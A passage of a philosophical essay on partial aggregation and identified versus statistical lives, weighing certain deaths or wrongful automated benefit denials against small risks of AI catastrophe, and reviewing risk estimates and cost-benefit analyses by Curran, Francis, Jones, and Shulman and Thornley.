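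He stops at the wheel mainly because he distinguishes doomed victims from luckless ones. The person with the gene was doomed as soon as the government released the dust, whereas the person under the wheel had an excellent chance and was unlucky. Steuwer repeats a story from Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for its truth, about a wartime air base whose pilots had a one-in-four chance of surviving. Sending half of them on one-way missions with extra bombs and sparing the rest would have doubled the number of survivors, but the base rejected the plan. Nir Eyal, an editor of *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, suggests that the plan is repellent because the commanders themselves would be killing the pilots.

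Lazar describes two bombs, one in an airport lounge and one in a subway station, that will each kill 100 people on average. More people pass through the subway station, so each person there is in less danger. It doesn't seem that a rescuer should run a greater risk to stop the airport bomb than the subway bomb. If so, what strangers owe people in danger depends little on how concentrated the danger is, at least when the expected number of deaths is the same.

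### One wrong denial or 800

Dana, the woman who will lose her home because an automated system wrongly denied her housing benefit, is in Ted's position. Suppose the agency's software covers eight million people and will wrongly deny 800 of them next year, with equally bad results (these figures are invented). A small legal charity can pay for either Dana's appeal or the expert work that would force the agency to repair the software.

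The charity has wronged nobody, so it owes no one redress. On the traditional ex ante view, it should help Dana, because each of the eight million has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrongly denied. On the ex post view, it should get the software repaired, because 800 of them will lose as much as she will. Most defenders of a limited priority for Dana would agree.

On Steuwer's view, the answer depends on how the software goes wrong. He discusses a vaccine that harms a few people, and asks whether the cause is a gene they already carry or a random mutation. A rule that rejects everyone whose surname is spelled differently in two databases is like the gene, because the mistake is already in the records and the people it affects are certain to be rejected unless someone repairs the software. A fault that occasionally swaps two files submitted at the same moment is more like the mutation,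 because its victims are harmed by bad luck.

Software usually gives the same answer to the same information, so many of its errors are of the first kind. Other cases will be mixed, because the faulty rule is already set but nobody can yet say who will lose a job and need to apply. But even if only ten of the 800 already have the fatal mismatch in their records, those ten have claims as strong as Dana's. Steuwer's version of the ex ante view then favours the repair, although nobody knows who they are.

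If the agency itself had to choose, it could not treat Dana's appeal as a favour, because it owes her a correct decision. But if it knowingly leaves the fault in place, it will owe correct decisions to 800 more people within a year. The charity should also consider that one person's case can expose a faulty system. Robert Williams's settlement in Detroit, for example, changed the city's rules for everyone. If Dana's appeal had even a one-in-100 chance of forcing the repair, it would prevent eight wrong denials on average, besides saving her home.

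## Does a small chance of mass death outweigh the certain loss of a few?

An official who saves Ted, the Californian, instead of stopping the New York lottery knows that 800 people will die. But a donor who pays for dying patients' treatment instead of research on AI risk doesn't know whether anyone will die as a result, because there may never be a catastrophe. Emma Curran and Tomi Francis have each asked what partial aggregation implies when the larger group will probably be unharmed, and they reach opposite conclusions.

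### Fifty expected deaths against ten

In Curran's case, Arthur can treat ten dying patients or fund research that cuts the risk of a fatal AI catastrophe in a country of 100 million people from one in a million to one in two million. The figures are invented, and many people think the real risk is far higher. The research lowers the expected number of deaths from 100 to 50, while the treatment prevents about ten. Someone who counts only expected deaths would fund the research even if the treatment could save 49 patients.

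Curran accepts this sum but denies that it settles what Arthur ought to do. In her driverless train case, enough late passengers would together lose more than the unconscious man on the track, but the bystander must still stop the train. If Arthur lets 100 million tiny risks outweigh ten lives, he may be making the same mistake as a bystander who lets the delays outweigh the man's life, depending on which claims people may add up.

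### Which claims may people add up?

The best-known version of partial aggregation is "Aggregate Relevant Claims", which the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve set out in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). On this view, a person's claim is stronger the more she stands to gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. The decision-maker ignores irrelevant claims, adds up the strength of the rest, and chooses the option with the greatest total.

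Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, holds that a smaller harm is relevant to a larger one if a person may avoid the smaller harm rather than save a stranger from the larger. People may give their own interests some extra weight, but only up to a point. A man about to become paraplegic may spend his own money on preventing this rather than on curing a dying stranger, so paraplegia is relevant to death, and enough cases of it can outweigh one death. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches are irrelevant to death, and no number of them can outweigh it.

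Many people share both judgements. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people in which 64% would prevent enough cases of paraplegia rather than one death, but would prevent the death rather than any number of headaches. Another 31% would prevent the death in both cases, and 4% thought that enough cases of either harm could outweigh it. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve suspects that people already interested in the question were more likely to take part.

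The theory has the odd consequence that adding an option someone will not take can change what she should do. Suppose that a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, that a billion severed fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia, and that a severed finger is irrelevant to a death. Someone who can prevent either the paraplegia or the severed fingers should prevent the severed fingers. If she has a third option, to save one person from death, the fingers become irrelevant and she should prevent the paraplegia.

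Voorhoeve thinks promises work the same way. A woman who wants to keep her spare room empty may decline to house an asylum seeker. If she has promised the room to a friend who now needs it, she may no longer keep it empty, but she may give it to the asylum seeker instead. Similarly, patients whom Arthur does not treat might still limit what else he may do with his money.

Voorhoeve considers only decisions whose results are certain. To apply his theory to Arthur, we need to know how strong a claim is when the harm may never happen.

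### Curran's argument for the ten patients

On the ex ante view, each patient has an overwhelming claim, because the treatment turns almost certain death into almost certain survival. The research improves each resident's chance of survival by only one in two million. Each patient's claim is stronger than any single resident's, so Arthur may fund the research only if the residents' claims are relevant and he can add them up.

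Curran uses an everyday case to argue that the claims of Arthur's 100 million residents fail Voorhoeve's test. Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across a road. Nobody else is around, and the child will probably die without help. Harry can't see far along the road, so if he crosses, there is a very small chance that a car will kill him. He must cross anyway. Since Harry may not put his own tiny risk of death ahead of the child's large one, his claim fails the test, just as a claim to avoid a headache would. The residents' claims fail for the same reason.

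The choking child example is persuasive as long as Harry is the only person at risk. Suppose instead that saving the child required a billion people to each take a one-in-ten-million risk of death. Each would be obliged to take the risk if asked alone, but it would be wrong to ask them all, because about 100 would die. If each would get a headache instead, believers in partial aggregation would still ask them all to help. So the test gives the right result for headaches but not always for risks.

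The ex post view seems to favour the research more, because it gives a full claim to whoever will in fact die. If each resident's risk were independent of everyone else's, about 100 people would die without the research and about 50 with it. Arthur would then be weighing the claims of about 50 people against those of 10, and Curran agrees that in that case someone who accepts partial aggregation and the ex post view should fund the research.

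But the catastrophe would kill either all 100 million residents or nobody, never 50 or 100 people. Each resident therefore has a possible claim against death, which Arthur must discount for the small chance that his donation makes the difference. This leaves each resident with one two-millionth of a full claim.

A reader of *Summary*, an online account of an earlier version of Curran's paper, asked why the ex post view should discount claims, since either 100 million people will die or none will. The reply was that without a discount, the view would forbid curing someone's severe migraine if the cure had a one-in-100-billion chance of killing a bystander. Waiting to see what happens would avoid the problem, but it wouldn't help someone who has to decide now.

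Curran then considers what Arthur could say to the ten patients if he let them die. With independent risks, he could say that about fifty other people would have died if he had saved them. With the all-or-nothing risk, he would have to admit that almost certainly nobody else would have died. She therefore thinks adding up the residents' claims would be disrespectful to the patients. Arthur must pay for the treatment on every version of non-aggregation and partial aggregation she considers.

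### Two objections to Curran

Curran argues that this result depends on how much Arthur can reduce the risk, not on how small the risk was to begin with. A donation that cut a risk from 10% to 9.99995% would do no more for any one person than his does. This is a good reply to the objection that she gets her result by choosing a tiny risk, but it limits her argument to interventions that make a small difference to each person. She allows that some efforts to help future people, such as leaving money in trust, might make a large difference to each.

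Another objection is that Arthur should decide which claims are relevant before he discounts them. An AI catastrophe would be as bad for each resident as the illness is for each patient, so all the claims would be relevant. He would then add up the residents' 100 million claims, discount the total, and find that 50 expected deaths outweigh ten.

Curran replies with the example of a new flight path over a remote island where one person lives. The route would save a great many travellers a lot of time but expose the islander to a tiny risk of death from a falling plane. If we ignore probability when we judge relevance, the islander has a full claim against death, which makes the travellers' claims irrelevant. It would then be wrong for airlines to use the route, however small the risk. Curran rightly finds this hard to believe. But her reply assumes that if the islander's claim is strong enough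 to remain relevant beside a claim against certain death, it must also be strong enough to make the travellers' claims irrelevant. Francis rejects this assumption.

### Francis's argument for New York

Francis compares 100 Texans who are certain to die with the all-or-nothing threat to New York, a one-in-10,000 chance of eight million deaths. An official can save the Texans or remove the threat, but not both. The threat amounts to 800 expected deaths, but whatever the official does, probably nobody in New York will die.

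The usual ex ante and ex post versions of partial aggregation favour the Texans. One of Francis's two premises in arguing for New York is that the official should stop the New York lottery, which will certainly kill 800 people, rather than save Ted, and should do so because the New Yorkers' claims are relevant and add up.

The other premise, which Francis calls the Individualist Restriction, is that the strength and relevance of a person's claim cannot depend on whether other people's claims can be satisfied along with it, or on how many equally strong claims there are on the other side. People with headaches might say that their claims together are stronger than a dying man's. The natural answer, that each claim must be relevant on its own, relies on the Individualist Restriction.

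Maria is one of the eight million New Yorkers. In the lottery, her one-in-10,000 risk of death gives her a relevant claim, even against Ted's certain death. By the Individualist Restriction, she would have the same claim if she were the only person in the lottery. She would also have it if all New Yorkers were going to live or die together, because her own risk would still be one in 10,000. The same is true of every other New Yorker, so all their claims are relevant to those of the Texans, and together they outweigh the claims of 100 people facing certain death. Francis adds that removing the threat does not seem disrespectful to the Texans, even if it turns out to be the wrong choice.

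### Three kinds of strength

This argument seems to make small risks too powerful. If Bill's one-in-100-million risk of death counted as a full claim against death, it would make other people's broken fingers irrelevant even if he were the only person in the lottery. Francis solves the problem by separating three senses of a claim's strength: how much it adds to the total, how well it can stay relevant beside stronger claims, and how far it can make weaker claims irrelevant.

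On his "Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance" view, a claim's contribution to the total and its power to make other claims irrelevant both depend on the person's expected loss. Whether the claim itself stays relevant depends on the worst harm the person might suffer, however unlikely. Suppose that death is a loss of 100 and a headache is a loss of 0.01.

| Claim | Contribution to the total | Ability to stay relevant | Power to make others irrelevant |
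|---|---|---|---|
| A Texan facing certain death | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A New Yorker with a 1 in 10,000 risk of death | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Someone certain to get a headache | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The 8 million New Yorkers each have a claim of 0.01, for a total of 80,000, and the 100 Texans each have a claim of 100, for a total of 10,000, so the official should protect New York. Eight million headaches would also total 80,000, but they shouldn't be weighed against the Texans' claims at all, because a headache is irrelevant to a death.

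On the same view, Arthur should fund the research. Each resident's expected loss falls by 100/2,000,000, so the residents' claims total 5,000, compared with 1,000 for the ten patients. The view also avoids the problem of Curran's island. The islander's claim would still be relevant when compared with a claim against certain death, but the islander's risk is too small to make the travellers' claims irrelevant. Airlines may therefore use the route if it saves enough people enough time.

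The view needs revising because almost any nuisance carries some risk of death. A passenger on the delayed train might have a one-in-a-billion chance of dying because of the delay, perhaps by reaching a hospital too late. Because the worst that could happen to her is death, her whole claim becomes relevant, including the part about being late. With enough passengers, the bystander should again let the man die. To avoid this, Francis could split each passenger's claim and count only her risk of death. Matching the man's claim would then take about a billion passengers, and with that many, the delay would be expected to kill one of them.

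### Migraines against a random death

The philosopher Joe Horton objects to any version of partial aggregation that lets trivial harms outweigh a statistical death. Suppose that one Californian, chosen at random, will die unless we intervene, but we could instead spare everyone in Texas a migraine. Each Californian has about a one-in-40-million chance of dying, so on Francis's view none of them has a claim strong enough to make the migraines irrelevant, and we should prevent the migraines if there are enough Texans. Horton finds it bizarre to accept this while holding that no number of migraines could outweigh the death of a known person.

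Francis accepts and defends the result. If only one Californian were at risk, preventing the migraines would be fine, just as people may drive to a pharmacy for aspirin even though cars sometimes kill pedestrians. Under the Individualist Restriction, putting other Californians at the same risk cannot make that person's claim stronger.

Francis also thinks that people already accept such trade-offs. Air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015, and in-flight entertainment systems make up between 0.003% and 0.01% of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making these systems causes between 100 and 330 deaths a year. Francis admits that the real figure could be very different, but it is very likely at least one, and it is not obvious that manufacturers should stop making them. If the factories instead leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known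 people with a rare allergy every year, it would be much more plausible that they should stop.

People seem to react differently to these cases, but this does not show that they are right to. They may tolerate deaths from pollution only because they cannot see whom it kills, which is the habit that critics of the preference for identified victims call a bias. Francis's argument about a single Californian is stronger, because anyone who rejects it must explain how other people's risks could strengthen the Californian's claim.

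On his view, being identified gives Ted no advantage over someone who faces a statistical death, but it can protect him from being outweighed by other people's convenience. Likewise, a faster automated system might be worth a tiny risk of wrongful arrest for each person if the benefits to the public are large enough. But once police know that a woman like Angela Lipps is in jail by mistake, no amount of convenience to other people could justify keeping her there.

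### Does it matter if everyone dies together?

Curran and Francis disagree about whether one person's claim can become irrelevant because of what would happen to other people. On the ex post view that Curran describes, the residents' claims are relevant if their risks are independent but irrelevant if they would all die together, even though each resident has the same chance of dying in both cases. The Individualist Restriction rules out this difference, and Francis calls the restriction the crux of his main arguments.

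An ex ante theorist can accept the restriction and still side with the Texans by treating small risks as irrelevant in every case. But the official must then save Ted and let 800 people die in the lottery. Resisting Francis's conclusion therefore means either leaving the 800 to die or letting a New Yorker's claim depend on whether her neighbours would die with her.

To see what the second option involves, suppose the eight million New Yorkers live in separate groups, each with an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being wiped out.

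| Number of groups | People in each | Chance that anyone dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 1 | Almost 100% | 800 |
| 10,000 | 800 | 63% | 800 |
| 100 | 80,000 | 1% | 800 |
| 1 | 8,000,000 | 0.01% | 800 |

Maria's risk is one in 10,000 in every row. Someone who would protect the New Yorkers in the top row but save the Texans in the bottom one has to say where in between Maria's claim stops being relevant. Partial aggregation already needs a threshold somewhere between headaches and paraplegia, so needing one here does not by itself defeat this view. But it is hard to explain to Maria why her claim stops counting when her own risk is the same.

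Curran answers that expected deaths matter only as a guide to what is likely to happen, and so to what we can say to the people we leave to die. In the top row, the official can tell the Texans that hundreds of others would have died. In the bottom row, he will almost certainly have let 100 people die without saving anyone else.

This is a serious consideration, but it leads to trouble when many people face the same choice. Suppose 10,000 towns of 80,000 people each face a separate one-in-10,000 chance of destruction, and each mayor can either remove the threat or save one dying patient. Any mayor who saves the patient can truthfully say that the town will probably be fine. But if every mayor saves the patient, they will save 10,000 patients and lose, on average, one town of 80,000. Societies face many separate threats of this kind, such as floods and epidemics. Curran notes that theories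 favouring the ten patients would probably also rule out much of what we now do about natural disasters.

A threat to all of humanity is different because there is only one humanity, so the losses cannot average out. The example of the mayors is therefore a strong reason to protect towns from floods but a weaker one to spend money on preventing a single, very unlikely AI catastrophe. Francis's argument does not depend on repetition, so it applies to both cases.

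The Individualist Restriction seems harder to give up than Curran's idea that Arthur must be able to point to likely deaths. Without the restriction, believers in partial aggregation lose their simplest answer to the people with headaches. Francis admits that someone could consistently reject both the restriction and full aggregation. But they would need another explanation of why headaches cannot add up to a death, and he invites ex post theorists to provide one.

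Curran is less committed to treating the ten patients than her argument may suggest. She says readers could instead take the argument as evidence against partial aggregation. She believes both that the bystander must stop the train and that people should at least be allowed to work on preventing catastrophes, and she suspects that no moral theory can consistently allow for both. Francis's view, once repaired, does seem to allow for both. On this view, the bystander must stop the train because lateness is irrelevant to death, and Arthur should fund the research because a small risk of death is relevant to death. But it requires accepting that enough migraines can outweigh a random death.

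### Choosing before anyone is ill

Some philosophers reject aggregation altogether. *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* (Moreno, 2022) starts from a case by John Taurek, where a supply of medicine can save either five people or one man who needs all of it. Taurek argued that there is nobody for whom five deaths are worse than one. On the version of this view that Moreno adopts, the owner of the medicine should toss a coin to give all six people an equal chance of being saved.

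Even people who hold this view can support saving the larger number if everyone agrees to the policy in advance. Before the six know how much medicine they will need, each is more likely to end up among the five than to be David, so each has a selfish reason to prefer a rule that saves the five. Moreno points out that nobody has to add up claims to reach this agreement.

The same reasoning applies to Arthur's country. Suppose the ten patients will be a random selection of its 100 million residents and nobody has fallen ill yet. A promise to pay for the treatment would improve each resident's chance of survival by one in ten million. The research would improve it by five in ten million, so every resident would be better off choosing the research.

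This is a good argument for a government that sets its budget before it knows who will need the money. Francis credits Otsuka with a similar suggestion, that a government could protect New York on these grounds without adding up anyone's claims. But Moreno requires the uncertainty to be real, and Arthur's patients are already ill. They can reply that a policy that was good for them last year will now kill them. Anyone who thinks each stage of a policy must be justifiable to the people it affects would take this reply seriously.

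### Malaria nets or AI research?

Few donors have the chance to save ten people for certain. *If contractualism, then AMF*, by Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, considers a more realistic choice. A donor can fund bed nets through the Against Malaria Foundation or work that slightly reduces the risk of human extinction. The article argues that ex ante contractualists should generally choose the nets.

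A Rethink Priorities paper begins with Scanlon's example of a worker in a transmitter room, whose electric shocks matter more than any number of viewers missing part of a football match. It then applies this judgement to risks. Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people have a 1% chance each. Protecting the 200 would prevent two expected deaths, and protecting Amy would prevent half of one. The paper argues that contractualists should probably still protect Amy, because a 1% risk is about as minor compared with a 50% risk as missing ten minutes of football is compared with the shocks. It also argues that malaria nets reduce some people's risk of death by much more than work to prevent extinction reduces anyone's.

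The comparison between Amy and the football match is doubtful. Hardly anyone thinks a viewer may leave the worker in agony to see the match, but many think a passer-by may refuse a 1% risk of death, even if taking it would remove a stranger's 50% risk. If they are right, the claims of the 200 are relevant by the test Curran takes from Voorhoeve, and together they outweigh Amy's. The comparison is more convincing for risks as small as those in Arthur's country.

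A commenter on the forum version of *If Contractualism, Then AMF* raised a different problem. Suppose Mary will certainly die of a rare disease unless someone pays a billion dollars for a cure. Each of 330 million Americans could pay about three dollars, and nobody's loss of three dollars compares with Mary's death, so contractualists should apparently buy the cure. But three dollars is close to the price of a malaria net, and each person who receives a net has only a small chance of dying without it. The same reasoning favours Mary over the nets, even if the nets would save tens of thousands of people. The commenter thinks contractualism turns the identified-victim effect into a moral principle.

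Another commenter suggested treating every claim against death as relevant to every other, whatever the probabilities. The claims of the people who need nets could then add up and outweigh Mary's, and Fischer endorsed this answer. But the same rule makes tiny risks of death from AI relevant too, as Francis concludes. This is a serious problem for Rethink Priorities because it removes the reason for choosing nets over research that prevents more expected deaths. Fischer could say that a risk of 0.3% is large enough to be relevant and one in two million is not, but he would then have to defend a threshold between them.

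Fischer also suggests comparing only the options that a philanthropist takes seriously, which would leave out Mary's billion-dollar cure. This avoids the problem without solving it, since a donor who did consider the cure would still have to buy it.

When asked about cases like Ted and the 800, Fischer called the problem "bad but not a dealbreaker", because every moral theory has some terrible implications. His aim is more modest than the article's title suggests. He thinks anyone who gives contractualism some credence should not put all their money into preventing extinction. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how a donor should divide the money.

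The result also depends on how much money the donor has. According to figures cited in the comments, malaria kills under 0.3% of people a year where the foundation works, and a net lasts about two years, so a net reduces an average recipient's risk of death by at most about 0.6 percentage points. A donor with 100,000 dollars can do this for some people but can hardly change anyone's risk from AI. With 100 million dollars, she can protect many more people from malaria, but each person's risk falls by the same amount as before. If she spent the money on AI research instead, all of it would go towards reducing one risk that everyone shares, so each person's benefit could keep growing as she spent more.

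If the risk is high and money can reduce it, a large enough budget might therefore give people stronger claims to AI research than to nets. Rethink Priorities concedes that preventing an AI catastrophe then "clearly beats" helping the global poor, even for contractualists, but doubts that most people should think the risk is that high or that easy to reduce.

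## How strong is each living person's own claim against AI catastrophe?

The strength of each living person's claim to protection from an AI catastrophe depends on how high the risk is and how far anyone can reduce it. On the ex ante view, it depends on how much a particular decision would lower that person's chance of dying.

### Estimates of the risk

Many discussions start from a 2023 survey of researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The organisers worded the question in four ways, and the median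 was 5% for three wordings and 10% for the other (AI Impacts, *FAQ*).

Newer estimates come mostly from individuals and range even more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), with Yoshua Bengio at 20%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These three estimates appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

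Forecasters disagree too. Kauk notes that the estimates of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, differ from those of subject experts by a factor of about ten. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts judged an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity about five times as likely if AI advances rapidly as if it advances slowly. Of the national security experts surveyed for IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% thought the chance of an AI catastrophe had already reached the level at which they would stop pushing to keep the American lead.

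Kauk also asked 241 language models the researchers' question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement adds little evidence because, as Kauk points out, the models probably learned the published estimates in training.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe as made-up numbers, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that no scientific method can settle the odds. Even a reliable estimate would not give a person's chance of dying. "Disempowerment" could leave everybody alive, and if a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity at random, each person's risk of dying in it would be a tenth of the probability that it happened.

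Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make this conversion for Americans. They count only events that kill at least five billion people, and start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. At least five-ninths of the world's population would die, so an American's own risk is about

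5/9 × 1.85% ≈ 1% per decade.

This is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. The same calculation for AI alone gives a risk of about 0.6% per decade. Hubinger's estimate is more than seventeen times that.

### Jones's calculation

The economist Charles Jones has worked out what it would be worth paying to avoid such a risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the usual American value of a statistical life, about 10 million dollars. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth

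1% × 10,000,000 = 100,000 dollars

to each person. That is more than the average American's share of a year's GDP, which is about 85,000 dollars. But the payment protects all the years a person has left, so it can be spread out. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones suggests, 5 to 10% of income a year might be reasonable before allowing for how well the money works.

Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of Americans. People stayed at home and businesses closed, and the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least 0.3%, so Jones argues that spending on a similar scale is not fanciful. He admits that nobody showed 4% was the right amount to give up for Covid.

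In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction, which comes once, at the end of ten years. With no spending, the risk is 1%. Spending a full year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%, and no amount of spending could lower it below 0.5%. The model gives no weight to future generations.

With these assumptions, the best choice in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level of spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and rises to 23.2% if it is 2%. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best level is 5.9%.

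Jones then ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, including initial risks between 0 and 2%. The best level of spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was best in about 65% of runs, and spending nothing was best in a third, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and spending nothing was best in only 13% of runs.

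These results are hard to reconcile with Jones's starting figure of 100,000 dollars a person for removing a 1% risk. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years of consumption, or 88,000 dollars at his figure of 56,000 dollars a year. It lowers each person's risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about 33,000 dollars at his starting figure. The 15.8% is also higher than the 5 to 10% a year that he suggests spending to remove the whole 1% risk.

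The mismatch seems to come from how the model handles time. Jones values a life at 180 years of consumption, but he compares this with spending over a ten-year period as if the period were one year. If all ten years count, even the first dollar of spending isn't worth it in his main case, because spending a year's output reduces the risk so little. Spending would be worthwhile only if the initial risk were about 2% or if spending reduced risk more than he assumes. The simulations use the same formula, so their averages are probably too high.

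Jones's general point still holds. At the researchers' median risk estimate of 5%, or Hubinger's 10%, substantial spending would be worthwhile even for selfish people who care nothing about later generations. But the case depends much more on how effective the spending is than Jones's headline figures suggest.

### What could 400 billion dollars buy?

Shulman and Thornley are far more optimistic. They propose a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they estimate would cost less than $400 billion. It includes monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, developing better protective equipment, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert and funding AI safety research. They expect it to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

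To make this plausible, they ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that differ only in the things we are unsure about. They judge that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds, but they have no data that could test this.

The rest is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The cut would save 181,500 American lives on average, worth 1.27 trillion dollars at seven million dollars each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses. Shulman and Thornley then discount heavily, as if all the benefit came at the end of the decade, which leaves 646 billion. About 80% of that, or 517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone justifies the programme's cost. If the programme cut the risk by 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely, the benefits would be more than five times the cost.

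In Jones's main case, the same $400 billion, about 1.4% of a year's American GDP, would lower the risk of extinction by only about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction 20 to 100 times as large. They value a life at less than Jones does, so the disagreement is entirely about how much the spending would reduce the risk.

Part of the gap could be real, since the programme covers three dangers and starts with cheap measures that governments have neglected. It budgets at most 10 billion dollars for AI, and most of the money goes to preventing pandemics. So its result is not an estimate of what spending 400 billion dollars on reducing AI risk would achieve.

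Governments have previously paid much less to avoid extinction than either calculation would justify. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should invest heavily, but compares his figures with American spending on asteroid defence. She estimates that about three billion dollars lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. For 340 million people, this prevents about 4,080 expected deaths, so the country paid roughly 750,000 dollars for each, a tenth of Jones's 7.5 million dollar benchmark for the same ten-year horizon.

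Chevalier offers two explanations. People may not share Jones's assumption that extinction is as bad as the sum of all the individual deaths, or they may not understand very small probabilities. In a 2023 survey, 60% of Americans said that asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority, which seems to favour the second explanation.

Each person has a claim because of what would happen to them, and they would lose the same life if everyone else survived. The strength of their claim therefore doesn't depend on whether extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths. Low spending on asteroids doesn't show that the claim is weak, because it reflects what Congress was willing to pay, and Congress might have been wrong.

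Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government, made a similar case in a May 2026 lecture, published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He cites Jones to show that people need no "heroic ethical assumptions" to take extinction seriously, because the lives of people already here are reason enough. He gives Jones's baseline as 8% of GDP, though that figure is the average of the simulations. He contrasts extinction with house fires, which have about a one in 300 chance of happening each year. Insurers can price fires because they have long records of them, but nobody has such a record for AI. He also points out that preventing extinction protects everyone, so each country is tempted to let others pay.

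### The price of a large risk

The value of a statistical life applies only to small risks, and Shulman and Thornley note that analysts often derive it from changes in risk of about one in 10,000. Multiplying it by the researchers' median risk of 5% gives $500,000 a person, and a 25% risk gives $2.5 million, more than most people could ever pay. For large risks, this multiplication overstates what people can pay for safety and understates what they would demand to accept the danger.

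The same difficulty arises when analysts learn who is in danger. Suppose a hazard will kill one of 1,000 people. If nobody knows who, each might pay 10,000 dollars to remove it, or 10 million dollars in total. Now suppose everyone learns it will kill Ruth. She offers all she can raise, say 500,000 dollars, and the other 999 offer nothing. The measured value falls to a twentieth of what it was, although removing the hazard still saves one life. But if people are asked instead how much they would accept to leave the hazard in place, Ruth may refuse any sum, in which case the value has no upper limit.

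Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, study in general how knowing who bears a risk affects the evaluation of policies. If social welfare is the sum of people's expected well-being, this knowledge makes no difference. It does affect the result of a cost-benefit analysis, in a direction that depends on whether analysts ask what people would pay or what they would accept, which policy is already in force, and whether the information concerns people's existing risk or the change in it. They conclude that cost-benefit analysis does not systematically favour identified lives, and suggest that politics may explain why public decisions seem to.

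So an official cannot justify favouring a trapped miner by saying that cost-benefit analysis requires it. This complication does not arise for an AI catastrophe that kills everyone, because everybody already knows who the victims would be and they all run the same risk. Some people would still pay more than others to avoid it because they are richer or more cautious, but these differences would not come from learning who the victims are.

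### How many days of life?

A person's risk is easy to confuse with how much a decision reduces it. On Hubinger's estimate, a person's risk is more than 10%, but if a grant lowers a 10% risk to 9.9999%, that person's claim to the grant rests on a reduction of one in a million. A small risk that someone could eliminate might support a stronger claim than a large risk that no one can change.

Converting reductions into time makes them easier to compare. As an illustration, take a person who would otherwise live another 40 years, or about 14,600 days. Lowering the risk of immediate death by one percentage point gives this person, on average,

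14,600 × 0.01 = 146 days.

The table does the same for smaller reductions. The smallest comes from Emma Curran's example of Arthur, a donor choosing between helping dying patients and funding AI research.

| Reduction in the risk of death | Average gain for a person with 40 years to live | Value at 10 million dollars per statistical life |
|---|---|---|
| One percentage point | 146 days | 100,000 dollars |
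| One in 10,000 | A day and a half | 1,000 dollars |
| Five in ten million | Ten minutes | 5 dollars |

These figures are averages. A person whose risk falls by one percentage point has a 99% chance of gaining nothing and a 1% chance of gaining 40 years. The figures also assume an immediate catastrophe. If it came in 20 years, the person would lose 20 years instead of 40, and every entry would be half as large. Someone aged 80 with eight years left would lose a fifth as much as this person in an immediate catastrophe.

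Detroit police held Robert Williams for thirty hours, close to the day and a half of life that a person gains on average from a one-in-10,000 cut in the risk of catastrophe. Most people would probably give up a day at the end of their lives to avoid what happened to him, since officers arrested him in front of his daughters and he had to live with it afterwards. So his loss was probably greater than the loss that such a cut prevents for any one person, and far greater than a loss of ten minutes.

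A year without benefits is harder to compare. Cutting the risk by one percentage point, which is worth 146 days of life, is worth as much as keeping the benefits if losing them would make the year about 40% worse. For someone with savings or a generous family, the year may be much less bad than that. For Dana, who will lose her home, the effects might last several years and amount to far more. Angela Lipps spent more than five months in custody, so her loss would exceed 146 days even if a day in jail were only as bad as losing a day of life.

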